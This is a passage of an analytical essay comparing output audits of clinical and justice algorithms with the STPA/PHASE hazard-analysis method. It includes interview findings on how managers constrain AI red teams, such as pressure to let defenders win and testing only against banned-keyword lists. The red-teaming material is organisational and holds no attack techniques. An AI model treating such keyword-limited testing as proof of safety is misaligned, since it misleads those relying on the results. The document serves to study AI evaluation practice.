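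In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the product, to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the study had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost, as intended.

Cost is still used as a target despite a published and replicated audit. In October 2025, Managed Healthcare Executive reported that an AI model had flagged 41% of the highest-spending patients, compared with 29% for an older method. An April 2026 article in the trade publication HIT Consultant recommended projected cost as a practical proxy for clinical severity. Neither article shows how many hospitals select patients this way.

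A process-oriented analyst might have found the problem sooner by asking what cost was standing in for. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy. But the checklist uses this case as its example, so it isn't evidence that anyone would have thought to ask the question beforehand.

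### Faults that the test data share

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with health because they had data on both. Often, though, the only record of the outcome has the same fault as the training data. If doctors had ordered fewer blood tests for infants of one ethnic group, some infections in that group would never have entered the records. The sepsis algorithm would learn to give those infants low scores, and the scores would seem correct when checked against the records.

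Pfohl and colleagues explain that when bias comes from how people framed the problem, collected the data or measured the outcome, auditors cannot detect the resulting errors from the data alone. They need to learn the structure of the bias from another source. The same difficulty arises when patients enter a dataset for reasons related to both their illness and their group. A model can then be ideal on that dataset and still mislead doctors about the wider population.

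Auditors can sometimes get around this limit. An auditor who suspects that blood tests are missing can look for independent evidence, such as later readmissions for infection. But she needs a reason to suspect this, and she is more likely to get one from a nurse who has watched doctors order tests than from another table of scores.

### Different users and untested combinations

Auditors also have to guess who will use a system and how. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely drew on user research. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, the red teamers gave vague and varied answers, including people who are easily misled, teenagers, and customers of the company's own shop. One participant's company recruited especially aggressive users to join its red team. These users may act much as attackers would, but testing with them would not show how a trusting user comes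 to harm.

Some problems appear only when parts that are sound on their own are combined. An engineer who tested an AI therapy product told Ren and colleagues that its psychological questionnaires were not faulty in themselves, but that users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. The psychologists who had advised on the product knew these questionnaires from clinics, where a person administers them. The company switched to shorter versions. This is one engineer's account, and Ren and colleagues did not measure how many users were affected or how badly.

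Auditors can catch problems like this if they test the algorithm together with the people who use it. Obermeyer and colleagues did so when they checked whether doctors corrected the risk score. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random enrolment among patients with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. The doctors therefore did little to remove the bias, and an audit of the algorithm alone could not have shown this.

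### A good audit that goes out of date

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to estimate the risk that a patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year using the original formula. Among patients in the riskiest tenth, 18.3% were hospitalized or died after the 2016 scores, compared with 14.3% after the 2020 scores. The researchers estimated 18,288 additional false positives. They found no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and most of the shifts in patient data coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic.

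Their figures suggest that the algorithm had hardly become worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Over the same period, the share of all veterans who entered hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score continued to flag about a tenth of patients. Even if it had caught the same share of these serious cases, the drop in their number would have lowered the 18.3% to about 14.4%.

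Offices in the health service used the flagged group to track how many high-risk veterans received palliative care, but fewer people in that group were now truly at high risk. A fully correct audit of the 2016 scores could still have misled a manager who relied on it in 2021. Repeating the audit every year would solve much of the problem, but someone would need to be responsible for repeating it and have the authority to change the score.

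### Results without an owner

The finding that Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8 does not show who should act. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a cost-based target, that the ethics and compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and that the doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is an interpretation of the published study and is not based on an investigation of what those people knew.

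In its 2019 reply, UnitedHealth defended the cost model as doing its job and said that health systems and doctors could address the gaps in care that the product identified. The hospitals had bought a score that the industry recommended for finding patients in need. An auditor can prove that using the model this way harms patients, but that doesn't settle whether the maker should change what the model predicts or the hospitals should stop using the score for this purpose. Settling that requires examining who made which decision and what each of them could have known.

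### Who decides what red teamers test

The same question of authority comes up before an audit begins. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with red teaming. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The participants included company staff, outside contractors, university researchers and a risk management expert. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

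Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it came just before public release. By then a serious finding is expensive. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the red team should let the blue team win. (The blue team consists of the people defending the system, often its own developers.)

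Another contractor's red team attacked a weather prediction system. It got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI, which exposed a fault in the system's architecture rather than in the model's answers. Neither the red team nor the blue team defending the system had the power to fix it. The organisation's leaders had at first considered using the red team's fake disaster reports for promotion, but they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

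Managers also limited the tests indirectly, by how they divided the work. At a social media company, four people monitored an AI that wrote comments under users' posts. Each was assigned a separate part of a list of banned keywords, and they discussed only the keywords on the list. The risk management expert, who tested a government chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Testers who work this way can be thorough and still never consider a harmful answer that contains none of the listed words.

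Staffing followed the same pattern. One government project assigned six junior red teamers to test a system that seventeen senior engineers defended, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, which would be enough to avoid regulators' attention. Better tools would not have changed that aim, and 11 of the 15 participants in the main round of interviews hoped for more from automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

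A university researcher told the interviewers that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs related to that training and become less inventive. This is another reason, besides launch-date pressure, to keep some reviewers apart from the product team.

The study is small, and Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' own contacts. Some of what they describe, such as keyword lists from government agencies, may be specific to China. They also did not compare well-staffed red teams with poorly staffed ones, so they cannot say how many more faults a larger team would have found. The interviews do establish that a clean red-teaming result can reflect a manager's instructions as much as the safety of the product, and an outsider who sees only the result cannot tell which it reflects.

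### What "missed by an output audit" should mean

The claim that output audits miss a hazard can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the audit someone actually ran did not find it. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health risk algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues later studied. It judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so the evaluation could not have revealed the gap in health. Obermeyer and colleagues later found the gap with an ordinary calibration test, so the case shows a weakness in that one audit rather than in output audits generally.

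A stronger claim is that any usual audit would miss the hazard, meaning that a competent auditor with the standard measures and normal access for that kind of product would have passed the system. This claim needs a date because standards change. Cost was the industry's usual measure in 2016, but an auditor who ignored health today would be overlooking a famous result. Whoever makes the claim also has to say what data the auditor would have had, which groups and outcomes she would have compared, and whether she would have watched anyone use the product, because there may be no settled standard to point to. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed health models produce biased results.

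The strongest claim about a hazard is that no possible audit of outputs could find it, and very few hazards qualify. One candidate is a hospital's breach of privacy rules when it assembled the training data for the sepsis alert, because a model trained on the same records with proper consent would give identical answers. Most of the biases that Pfohl and colleagues call undetectable do not qualify, because an auditor could expose them by collecting new data. The doctor's overtrust does not qualify either, because an auditor could find the delay by timing her blood tests in a trial on the ward.

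For a company deciding whether to pay for a hazard analysis on top of its audits, the hazards that matter are those a competent audit would miss in practice. If only a careless audit would miss a hazard, the company could hire a better auditor instead. If the company counted only hazards that no conceivable audit could find, it would ignore the risk of doctors who trust the AI too much. A trial on a hospital ward could detect that problem, but hardly any company would run one to look for it.

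## How a process-oriented hazard analysis is carried out

STPA is a procedure for identifying possible problems from a description of a system, before an accident reveals them. One such problem is that doctors may take a silent alert as good news, which someone has to suspect before a hospital pays for a trial on the ward. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the procedure into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and explain how each could come about. PHASE keeps these steps but changes what an analyst considers at each one.

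Rismani and colleagues illustrate their guideline with a judge in a criminal trial who uses COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about. The example is simplified for teaching. For instance, the judge types the data into the software herself, a task a real court might leave to its staff. But it is short enough for readers to trace a loss to its possible causes, and some of its gaps show where an analyst needs to take care.

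### Losses, boundaries and hazards

Analysts first ask what each stakeholder values and restate the answers as losses, so that a patient's interest in staying alive becomes "loss of life". In PHASE, they consider three categories of loss. Safety-critical losses are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, occur when a system falls short of people's expectations. Sociotechnical losses include injustice and invasions of privacy. To find these, analysts consult regulations and a published taxonomy of algorithmic harms, whose categories include stereotyping a group and giving it worse service. The final list usually has four to six losses and should never have more than ten.

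STPA's definition of a loss already covers, in principle, anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable. PHASE keeps this definition and adds prompts to help analysts think of losses they might overlook. An engineer who has spent her career on aircraft brakes will think of injury without help, but she may not think of stereotyping.

Rismani and colleagues list four losses for COMPAS: privacy, justice, the judge's credibility and Northpointe's reputation. They instruct analysts to check for safety-critical losses first, but they do not list death or injury. A court could release a defendant because of a mistakenly low score, and that person could then hurt someone.

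Next, the analysts choose system boundaries. The choice depends on what the designers control, what the analysts can find out, and the purpose of the analysis, which a regulation may set. Rismani and colleagues draw boundaries around activities, such as preparing data or using the product, because developers choose a model's data and design but have little control over what it learns. In the COMPAS example, the boundaries include data preparation, model development and the judge's use of the score.

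Products with many uses need narrower boundaries. "Use of the demo" is too vague for an image generator, because an analyst cannot tell which hazards anyone could control within it. If the boundary encloses one use, such as making a storyboard for a client, the analyst can examine the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. The drawback is incomplete coverage, since a company whose chatbot has hundreds of uses would have to choose a few to analyze and could choose the wrong ones.

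The analysis then lists two to six hazards for each boundary. When Northpointe prepares the data, it might fail to anonymise them properly or might leave out specific racial groups. Hazards during model development include inaccurate predictions of reoffending and developers not understanding how the model makes its predictions. In the courtroom, the judge might misunderstand or misuse the prediction, or misuse the system.

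The courtroom hazards are badly worded by the standards of Leveson and Thomas, because they name the judge's mistake instead of a state of the court as a whole. A better version would be "the court sentences a defendant using a score that does not describe him". The judge's misunderstanding could cause this state, but so could software that has loaded a different person's record. An analyst who started from the judge's mistakes could easily overlook the second cause.

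### Who controls what

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, placing controllers with more authority nearer the top. Downward arrows represent control actions, which constrain whatever is below, and upward arrows represent feedback. Sideways arrows represent information passed between colleagues without constraining anyone. The analyst also notes each controller's rules for acting and its picture of the process, called its process model.

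Rismani and colleagues list four things a controller needs: a goal, actions that can achieve it, up-to-date information about the process, and a broader understanding of how the process works. Suppose the developers of the sepsis alert want doctors to respond to alarms and can change the alarm threshold. If nobody tells them how doctors are responding, which appears on the diagram as a missing upward arrow, they lack the information to change the threshold sensibly.

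According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to make flaws obvious, such as controllers who act without the necessary feedback or feedback that goes to people who can do nothing about it. The diagram could also help a company tell a weak team from an isolated one. A fairness team that reports regularly to a product manager but cannot change or stop anything would have arrows carrying information out but no control actions. An isolated team would have no arrows to the teams that need its findings. This works only if the diagram shows the authority that teams actually have, which may differ from the organisation chart.

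In the COMPAS example, the judge is a controller and the COMPAS software is the process she controls. Entering data is her control action, and the score is her feedback. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with a similarly simple diagram, with three or four controllers and processes and four or five control actions, then refining it.

An AI component's role depends on whether people must follow its output. The score is feedback if the judge is free to ignore it, but if a rule obliged her to follow it, the software would be controlling her decision and the analyst would have to move it above her on the diagram. For the sepsis alert, Rismani and colleagues drew one version for a hospital where doctors may ignore the alarm and another for one where they must use it. Many real cases would lie in between, such as when a doctor is formally free to ignore an alarm but knows she will have to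 justify herself if the infant dies.

This attention to changing roles is one of PHASE's main adaptations, but it may uncover few extra hazards. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. An analyst who wrongly draws a control action as feedback will still consider what happens if it is late or missing in the fourth step. The distinction between control and feedback probably matters more for assigning responsibility. For example, a hospital that requires its doctors to follow an alert has a weaker case for blaming a doctor who followed it.

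### When an action is unsafe

In the third step, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to act; acts when acting is harmful; acts too early, too late or in the wrong order; or continues for too long or stops too soon. Leveson and Thomas say that these categories are provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances within each one and may miss some.

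A full statement has five parts: the source (the controller), the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the resulting hazard. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brake controller (source) provides (type) the brake command (action) during a normal take-off (context), so the aircraft slows down when it needs to accelerate (hazard). The statement would be useless without the context, since the same command is essential on landing. The context also has to describe the actual conditions. "When the controller believes the aircraft is landing" is a possible cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

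The COMPAS example works through one control action, the judge's entry of data.

| Way of being unsafe | Entry in the COMPAS example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The judge does not provide the key information |
| Provided | The judge enters incorrect information |
| Too early or too late | Not applicable |
| Applied too long or stopped too early | Not applicable |

The last entry is right, because submitting data has no duration. The entry on timing is doubtful, because a judge could submit the data before the court has corrected an error in the defendant's record, or look at the score only after deciding on the sentence. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas recommend rechecking every "not applicable" entry.

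In the example, the context is that the judge is entering the required data, which repeats the action without saying what makes it dangerous. A fuller statement would be that the judge enters someone else's conviction when she is about to use the score to set a sentence, so the court relies on a score that does not describe the defendant. Sentencing is also a control action, and it is where an injustice would take effect. An analyst who examined only data entry would miss the case where a judge enters every fact correctly but gives the score too much weight.

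In their own cases, Rismani and colleagues found that most unsafe actions were malfunctions, poor design decisions, misuse, or breakdowns in communication between teams. They add that for AI, whether an action is unsafe often depends more on the organisation around it than on technical timing. While a brake command is too late if the runway is about to end, a fairness requirement is too late if the data team has already filtered the training set and has no time to do it again.

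### Why someone would take an unsafe action

The fourth step is to explain each unsafe action with one or more loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe action: the controller may have broken down, may be following a bad rule, may have received a harmful instruction from another controller, or may have an inaccurate model of the process. If the model is inaccurate, the analyst also has to explain why. The feedback may have been wrong, late or missing, or the controller may have misinterpreted it.

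The automatic brakes show why this extra explanation matters. While the anti-skid system is operating, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero. The brake controller could then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake. An analyst who had written only "wheel sensor failure" would have missed this scenario, because the sensor is working. Thomas (2024) similarly attributes a crash like that of the Mars Polar Lander to a signal that misled the computer.

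Rismani and colleagues offer two scenarios to explain why a judge might enter incorrect information. She may not know what data COMPAS needs, or the software may return a score without any comment on the quality of the data she entered. If she leaves out key information, the reason may be that the software has no place to enter it. In the full chain, the defendant loses his claim to justice because the court misuses the system. The court misuses it because the judge entered wrong information, having misunderstood what to enter and seen no warning from the software.

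An ordinary accuracy audit would probably miss this chain, since it would use data that someone had already cleaned. An auditor who compared what judges typed with the official court records would find it, but she would first need a reason to ask for the records.

PHASE analysts look for four recurring kinds of scenario: missing feedback between teams, users' mistaken ideas of what the system can do, malfunctioning components, and capabilities that outgrow their safeguards. Feedback is missing when, for example, developers train a model on data that another group collected years earlier and cannot report problems back to that group. Capabilities outgrow their safeguards when a developer retrains or updates a model, or customers start using it for something new, while the filters, staff training and procedures stay the same. For example, a court might start using a score in sentencing that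 it had tested only for bail decisions.

Rismani and colleagues go too far in describing this last kind as unique to AI. Leveson and Thomas already included rules that become inadequate over time because of changes, and the changed catalyst at Moerdijk is an example. AI is distinctive in how fast and unpredictably the change can come. An update can give a model new abilities overnight, and its developers may learn about some of them from users.

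PHASE also omits a second type of scenario that Leveson and Thomas require, in which the controller does the right thing but the action has no effect, as when a pilot brakes correctly on a runway so wet that the wheels slide. The PHASE guideline defines loss scenarios only as circumstances that lead to an unsafe control action. Suppose a safety team orders a stricter filter in good time, but the change never reaches the version that customers use. The team has done nothing unsafe, so an analyst working backwards from its unsafe actions would not find the problem, though she might if her diagram included the engineers who release new versions. Using both types of scenario would be safer.

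The fourth step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. PHASE analysts brainstorm, and the guideline suggests that two to five scenarios per unsafe action are fairly easy to find. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal method that gives each scenario a fixed structure, like the one for unsafe control actions. The method is meant to help newcomers who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. PHASE follows the older 2018 version, although its intended users, such as product managers and machine learning engineers, are mostly newcomers to STPA.

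### From a scenario to a requirement

Identifying a scenario helps prevent losses only if someone then changes the system. Leveson and Thomas turn each hazard and each unsafe action into a constraint by inverting it. For example, "The brake controller brakes during a normal take-off" becomes "the brake controller must not brake during a normal take-off". Each constraint stays linked to the unsafe action, the hazard and the losses, so an engineer who later wants to remove it can look up its purpose.

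Rismani and colleagues say that requirements for AI can be technical (such as removing a feature from the dataset), institutional (such as a rule for how two teams communicate) or regulatory (such as an assessment before sale). But they say that writing requirements is outside the scope of their guideline, and the COMPAS example ends with the scenarios.

It would follow from those scenarios, though the guideline does not say so, that the court must not consider a COMPAS score until the defendant's lawyer has had the chance to correct the data behind it. The defendant is likely to notice a conviction that is not his. The court's chief administrator could own this requirement, because a court can impose it without waiting for Northpointe to change the software. The administrator could also count the corrections to see how often judges enter wrong data, which would provide some of the feedback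 missing from the scenarios. The administrator would need the power to withhold a score from a judge. Without that power, the administrator would have a duty and no means of carrying it out, as many responsible AI staff do.

The requirement also introduces a new way to fail, since an overworked lawyer could approve the data without reading them. The analyst therefore has to add the lawyer to the diagram and repeat the third and fourth steps. STPA analysts expect to go through these steps several times.

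Inverting an unsafe action to get a safety constraint works less well when the controller is a machine learning model. For example, "the alert does not sound when an infant has sepsis" becomes "the alert must sound whenever an infant has sepsis", which no such model could guarantee. A more useful constraint applies to the people around the model and requires doctors to carry out their usual checks on an infant whether or not the alert has sounded.

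The hospital still has to decide how many missed infants it can accept. STPA offers little help with that because it is a worst-case method that deliberately avoids estimating probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reject numerical targets such as fewer than five undetected brake failures in a billion flights, because nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets them. But the error rates of a sepsis alert are far higher, so once hazard analysis has identified which rate matters, an output audit can measure it on a few hundred patients.

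### Fairness, privacy and safety in one table

PHASE is supposed to connect the work of separate safety, fairness and ethics teams by recording every kind of loss in the same way and tracing each loss to someone who can act on it. The table below shows this for part of the COMPAS example. The hazards and most of the losses come from Rismani and colleagues. Loss of life or health is added here, and the roles in the last column are illustrative.

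| Loss | Hazard | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | The data leave out specific racial groups | Northpointe's data team |
| Privacy | The data are not properly anonymised | Northpointe's data team |
| Justice, the judge's credibility | The judge misunderstands the prediction | The judge and the court's training staff |
| Life or health (added) | The model predicts reoffending inaccurately | Northpointe's model developers |

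In many companies, a fairness specialist would look for the missing racial groups and a privacy specialist would check the anonymisation. Here the data team has to deal with both hazards, and the measures may conflict. The privacy specialist might want to delete race and home address because they help to identify people, but the fairness specialist needs the race data to check whether every group is covered. If each sends separate instructions, the data team will have to settle the conflict itself or will follow the latest instruction. Listing both hazards in one table lets the specialists see the conflict before anyone deletes a column.

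An investigator can also trace a harm back to its source. Rismani and colleagues explain that if the sepsis alert contributed to a wrong diagnosis, she could follow the diagram back to a gap in the data, a weakness in the model or a doctor's misunderstanding of the alarm. She might find two causes together, such as a type of infant missing from the data and a doctor who did not know the alert was unreliable for such infants. Teams that each examined only their own part might judge both problems too small to matter.

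Naming someone in a table does not give them time or authority. Leveson and Thomas say that separating safety staff from the engineers who make design decisions is a common mistake, because safety work then becomes a check after the fact with almost no effect on the design. One arrangement they suggest is to place some safety engineers in the project and others in quality assurance, with different duties. This would fit the earlier finding that reviewers need both good information and some independence from the launch date. But a company could complete every step of PHASE without making this organisational change.

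### The four claimed benefits

Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that arise from the system as a whole, take account of social factors, trace harms to the people who can reduce them, and keep track of new hazards as a system changes. They acknowledge that STPA already covers whole systems, and say that PHASE adds a wider list of losses, flexible roles for AI components, and scenarios about changing capabilities.

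The claim about social factors is the most directly connected to something new in PHASE, the prompts for sociotechnical losses. Tracing comes almost entirely from STPA, whose analysts have always linked each scenario to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. The claim about changing systems has the least support. An analyst can redraw a diagram after an update, but somebody has to notice the update and have time to redraw it. The sepsis alert and an insulin controller from another case were still research projects when they were analysed, so neither case tested whether a team would keep its analysis current once a product was in use.

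All four benefits come from the lead author's reflections on her own analyses, which her co-authors reviewed. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it cannot show that another analyst would get the same benefits, or that the lead author would not have got them by using plain STPA with a good list of AI harms.

### Influence that is not control

Rismani and colleagues concede that describing human relationships in terms of control and feedback limits how well an analyst can represent shared decisions and social influence, and they offer no remedy. Leveson and Thomas provide a partial answer, since they do not limit control to orders that people obey. Managers who set priorities and airlines that write standard procedures also exercise control, and analysts are expected to consider what happens when people ignore those priorities or procedures. Analysts can also draw sideways arrows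 to show colleagues exchanging information.

These replies deal with the cruder version of the objection, that STPA treats people like valves, but they deal less well with persuasion. The third step covers only control actions, so an analyst does not check a conversation between equals against the four ways a control action can be unsafe. In the fourth step, she would consider a message that arrived late or not at all. But if a junior doctor has all the right information and gives in to a confident senior colleague, an analyst looking for missing feedback could overlook the case because every message was received.

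Differences in power are similarly difficult to capture. For example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer might negotiate a guilty plea, both knowing that the defendant has a high score. The defendant might accept a harsher deal because he fears how a judge would interpret the score. An analyst could draw the prosecutor's offer as a control action and the score as information that influences it. This would usefully show that the score affects cases that never reach trial. But the diagram would not show how much the score weakened the defendant's position, or whether he had a real choice. The analyst would have to talk to defendants and their lawyers to learn that.

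Grouping people in a diagram can hide the divisions that a study of silos is about. To keep diagrams manageable, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start by combining individuals, for example by treating two or three pilots as one flight crew. If an analyst combined a company's safety, legal and product managers into one "launch committee", the diagram would show a single controller approving the release, but not that the safety manager objected and lost the vote. The analyst can split the committee into separate controllers later, but only if she already suspects that its members disagree.

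### Social factors that analysts leave out

STPA analysts can choose whether to include people, institutions and social pressures in a diagram. Rismani and colleagues admit that this flexibility can weaken an analysis if the analysts are careless, but they argue that others can see and challenge omissions because listing the losses is an explicit first step. They also recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results, and they call for industry standards on what a good analysis should contain.

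Their own work gives mixed support to this reply. In the sepsis analysis, they state that they left nurses and parents out of the clinical diagram for simplicity. A reader can therefore object, as the reply requires, and should, since a nurse may be the first to notice that an infant looks ill. The COMPAS example, by contrast, lists four losses without noting that loss of life or health is missing. The list looks complete, and only a reader who thinks of victims of crime will notice the omission. None of the hazards or scenarios mentions the defendant either.

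An explicit list helps most when its readers have different interests from the people who wrote it. A public defender would probably have quickly asked about the defendant, and a victims' organisation about public safety. The recommendation to use diverse analysts, which the paper places among its limitations, therefore deserves more prominence. It is also the easiest to skip, because one trained analyst can complete every step alone.

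### Losses without an agreed threshold

Rismani and colleagues recognise that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, whereas many harms from AI are contested. Aviation authorities, for example, have agreed how far apart aircraft must fly, so an analyst can write that distance into a constraint, but there is no agreed limit on how much injustice a risk score may cause. Rismani and colleagues argue that writing down the losses at the start gets stakeholders to discuss which harms have priority and makes the need for consensus clear.

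COMPAS is a hard test of this argument. Everyone in the dispute could have accepted "loss of justice" as an entry on the list and still disagreed about whether justice requires equal error rates or calibration. Almost no score can satisfy both. An analyst who writes the hazard as "the model makes more false accusations against Black defendants" has sided with equal error rates, while one who writes "the score means different things for different races" has sided with calibration. A vague hazard would avoid the dispute, but then nobody could say whether Northpointe had prevented it.

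Stakeholders can rank losses in STPA, which helps when two losses conflict, but the ranking depends on who takes part. Northpointe, judges and defendants would probably rank them differently. The handbook allows managers, regulators or customers to define the losses, but defendants do not belong to any of these groups. Rismani and colleagues recommend participatory research with affected communities for this purpose, but do not explain whose view should prevail if the communities and the company disagree.

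It is still better to debate the definition of fairness before development, when Northpointe could have built a different score, than after a newspaper has published the error rates. An analyst can also record which definition the company chose, who chose it and who objected. But someone with the authority to choose the definition, such as a legislature or a court, has to make that choice.

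## Case analyses of AI products

Rismani and colleagues cite three cases beyond COMPAS as evidence that STPA works on AI systems. The lead author analysed them with the ordinary STPA handbook and wrote the PHASE guideline afterwards, drawing on her experience of where the handbook had needed interpretation. The cases are therefore evidence about STPA as used by an AI researcher, and only indirectly about the guideline.

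### Three systems and nine diagrams

The systems differ in how they learn and in how much they leave to people. The Dutch sepsis alert uses linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, and a doctor decides what to do about each alarm. The second system, which researchers in Canada are developing, would set insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. It would run in an artificial pancreas, a device that combines a glucose monitor with an insulin pump. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. The third system, a text-to-image model, makes pictures from written prompts, and a filmmaker uses it to sketch a storyboard for a client.

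For the sepsis alert, the lead author met the developer and a data scientist, then worked mainly from their published paper. For insulin, she worked with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom was developing dosing algorithms. According to the PHASE paper, they met monthly for eight months, but its supplement describes bi-weekly meetings from February to August 2023, which could mean nearly twice as many meetings. For text-to-image models, she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, drawing on both developers and artists.

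The sepsis alert and the insulin algorithm were still research projects, and the text-to-image system was a composite that the lead author pieced together from her interviews and from public documents such as the data card for Parti, a Google model. None of the three was a particular product with customers, so she had no record of accidents or complaints to compare with the hazards she identified.

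She drew three boundaries for each system and a control diagram for each boundary, which makes nine diagrams in all.

| System | Boundary | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Data collection and processing | 5 | 9 |
| Sepsis alert | Model development and evaluation | 5 | 12 |
| Sepsis alert | Clinical use | 3 | 12 |
| Insulin dosing | Algorithm in the artificial pancreas | 2 | 17 |
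| Insulin dosing | Design of the algorithm | 2 | No count given |
| Insulin dosing | Patient care | 2 | No count given |
| Text-to-image | Processing of training data | 3 | 22 |
| Text-to-image | Integration with other models | 3 | 16 |
| Text-to-image | The filmmaker's use | 3 | 9 |

The analyses list 28 hazards in total and, for the seven boundaries with a count, 97 unsafe control actions. These totals are a poor measure of danger. The longest list of unsafe actions is for preparing training pictures, while the artificial pancreas, which could kill a patient, has only two hazards. The totals also depend on how much the analyst examines. For the training pictures, she identified six control actions and analysed four.

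Rismani and colleagues do not count loss scenarios consistently. They give four broad ones for the sepsis data, seven for the artificial pancreas, and one or two for each unsafe action by the filmmaker, the client or the viewer. For the text-to-image analysis, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three boundaries, or about a working week in total, not counting the interviews.

### Insulin doses and image filters

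The two hazards for the artificial pancreas are a dose that is too large and a dose that is too small. Any diabetes doctor could have named both without the diagram, which is more useful for showing how a wrong dose could happen. The monitor sends glucose readings to the algorithm, which sets the amount and the time, and the pump delivers the insulin. No arrow runs from the patient back to the algorithm or the pump. If the real device matched this diagram, a patient who felt faint could not stop the next dose.

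The seven loss scenarios include a broken monitor, a damaged valve and a badly designed reward. At the design boundary, Rismani and colleagues explain that an algorithm rewarded for bringing glucose down quickly may do so at the expense of the patient's long-term health. Developers might also train it in a simulation that leaves out some groups of patients. People with other illnesses and people from minorities often don't qualify for the clinical trials that determine standard doses. One reason for developing the algorithm was to serve them better, but a narrow simulation could reproduce the gap in the trials.

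When the lead author drew the system boundary around the device alone, she found no unsafe action directly related to social or ethical risks. She identified the concern about patients being left out when she extended the boundary back to the design stage. Someone auditing the device's outputs could also find this problem by simulating many kinds of patients, but would have to know which kinds the developers had left out.

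The text-to-image case is the most relevant to divided teams. In the diagrams, a responsible AI team sets requirements for filters and a product team applies them. In one scenario, the responsible AI team is overloaded with reviews and sends its requirements late, so the product team filters the training images with old settings. The filters may leave harmful images in the dataset and remove images of some groups. A company would probably record these as a safety fault and a fairness fault, although the same delay caused both. Separate audits of the finished model could reveal both faults, but each team might try to fix its own without learning about the delay.

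Other hazards come from combining models. A public demo of an image generator usually has one filter that screens the prompt and another that screens the image. Suppose, hypothetically, that each filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, independently of the other. Each might look acceptable by itself, but together they would block 9.75%. In one of the scenarios, the product team gets no feedback from the second filter, so it might not know how many harmless requests are blocked. A tester could also find this problem without STPA, by running harmless prompts through the whole demo and counting the refusals.

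Rismani and colleagues say they also found hazards that, to their knowledge, nobody had recognised before. Their example is the effect of English-word filters on lexical change (change in the words people use). A hazard that was both new and real would be the best result a case analysis could produce, but they do not explain how the filters would have this effect or offer evidence that they have had it.

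The six losses for this case are creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, based on what artists, engineers and responsible AI staff told the lead author they valued. The known hazards covered by the analysis include the creation of sexual images without the subject's consent, but none of the six is clearly a loss to the person depicted. In the interviews, reputation meant that of the artist, the development team or the company. Some of the unsafe actions have little to do with AI, such as a client giving the filmmaker a vague brief.

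### Features that exist because a doctor was worried

One hazard in the sepsis case is that the training data may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. Machine learning researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

When a doctor suspects sepsis, she orders a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria, and the order goes into the infant's record. If the developers use the order as a feature, the model will learn that infants with an order often have sepsis. This pattern is real, but it doesn't help because the alert has to sound before the doctor thinks of ordering the test.

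The following numbers are invented. The developers hold back the records of 1,000 infants from training. Of these infants, 100 have sepsis. The records show a culture order for 90 of the infants with sepsis and 45 of the other 900. For simplicity, the model gives an alarm whenever a record shows an order.

| | On the complete records | Before any doctor suspects sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Septic infants with an alarm | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
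| Other infants without an alarm | 855 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Share of all infants classified correctly | 94.5% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.5 |

Sensitivity is the share of infants with sepsis that the alert flags, and specificity is the share of infants without sepsis that it does not flag. For a yes-or-no alert like this one, the AUC is the average of the two.

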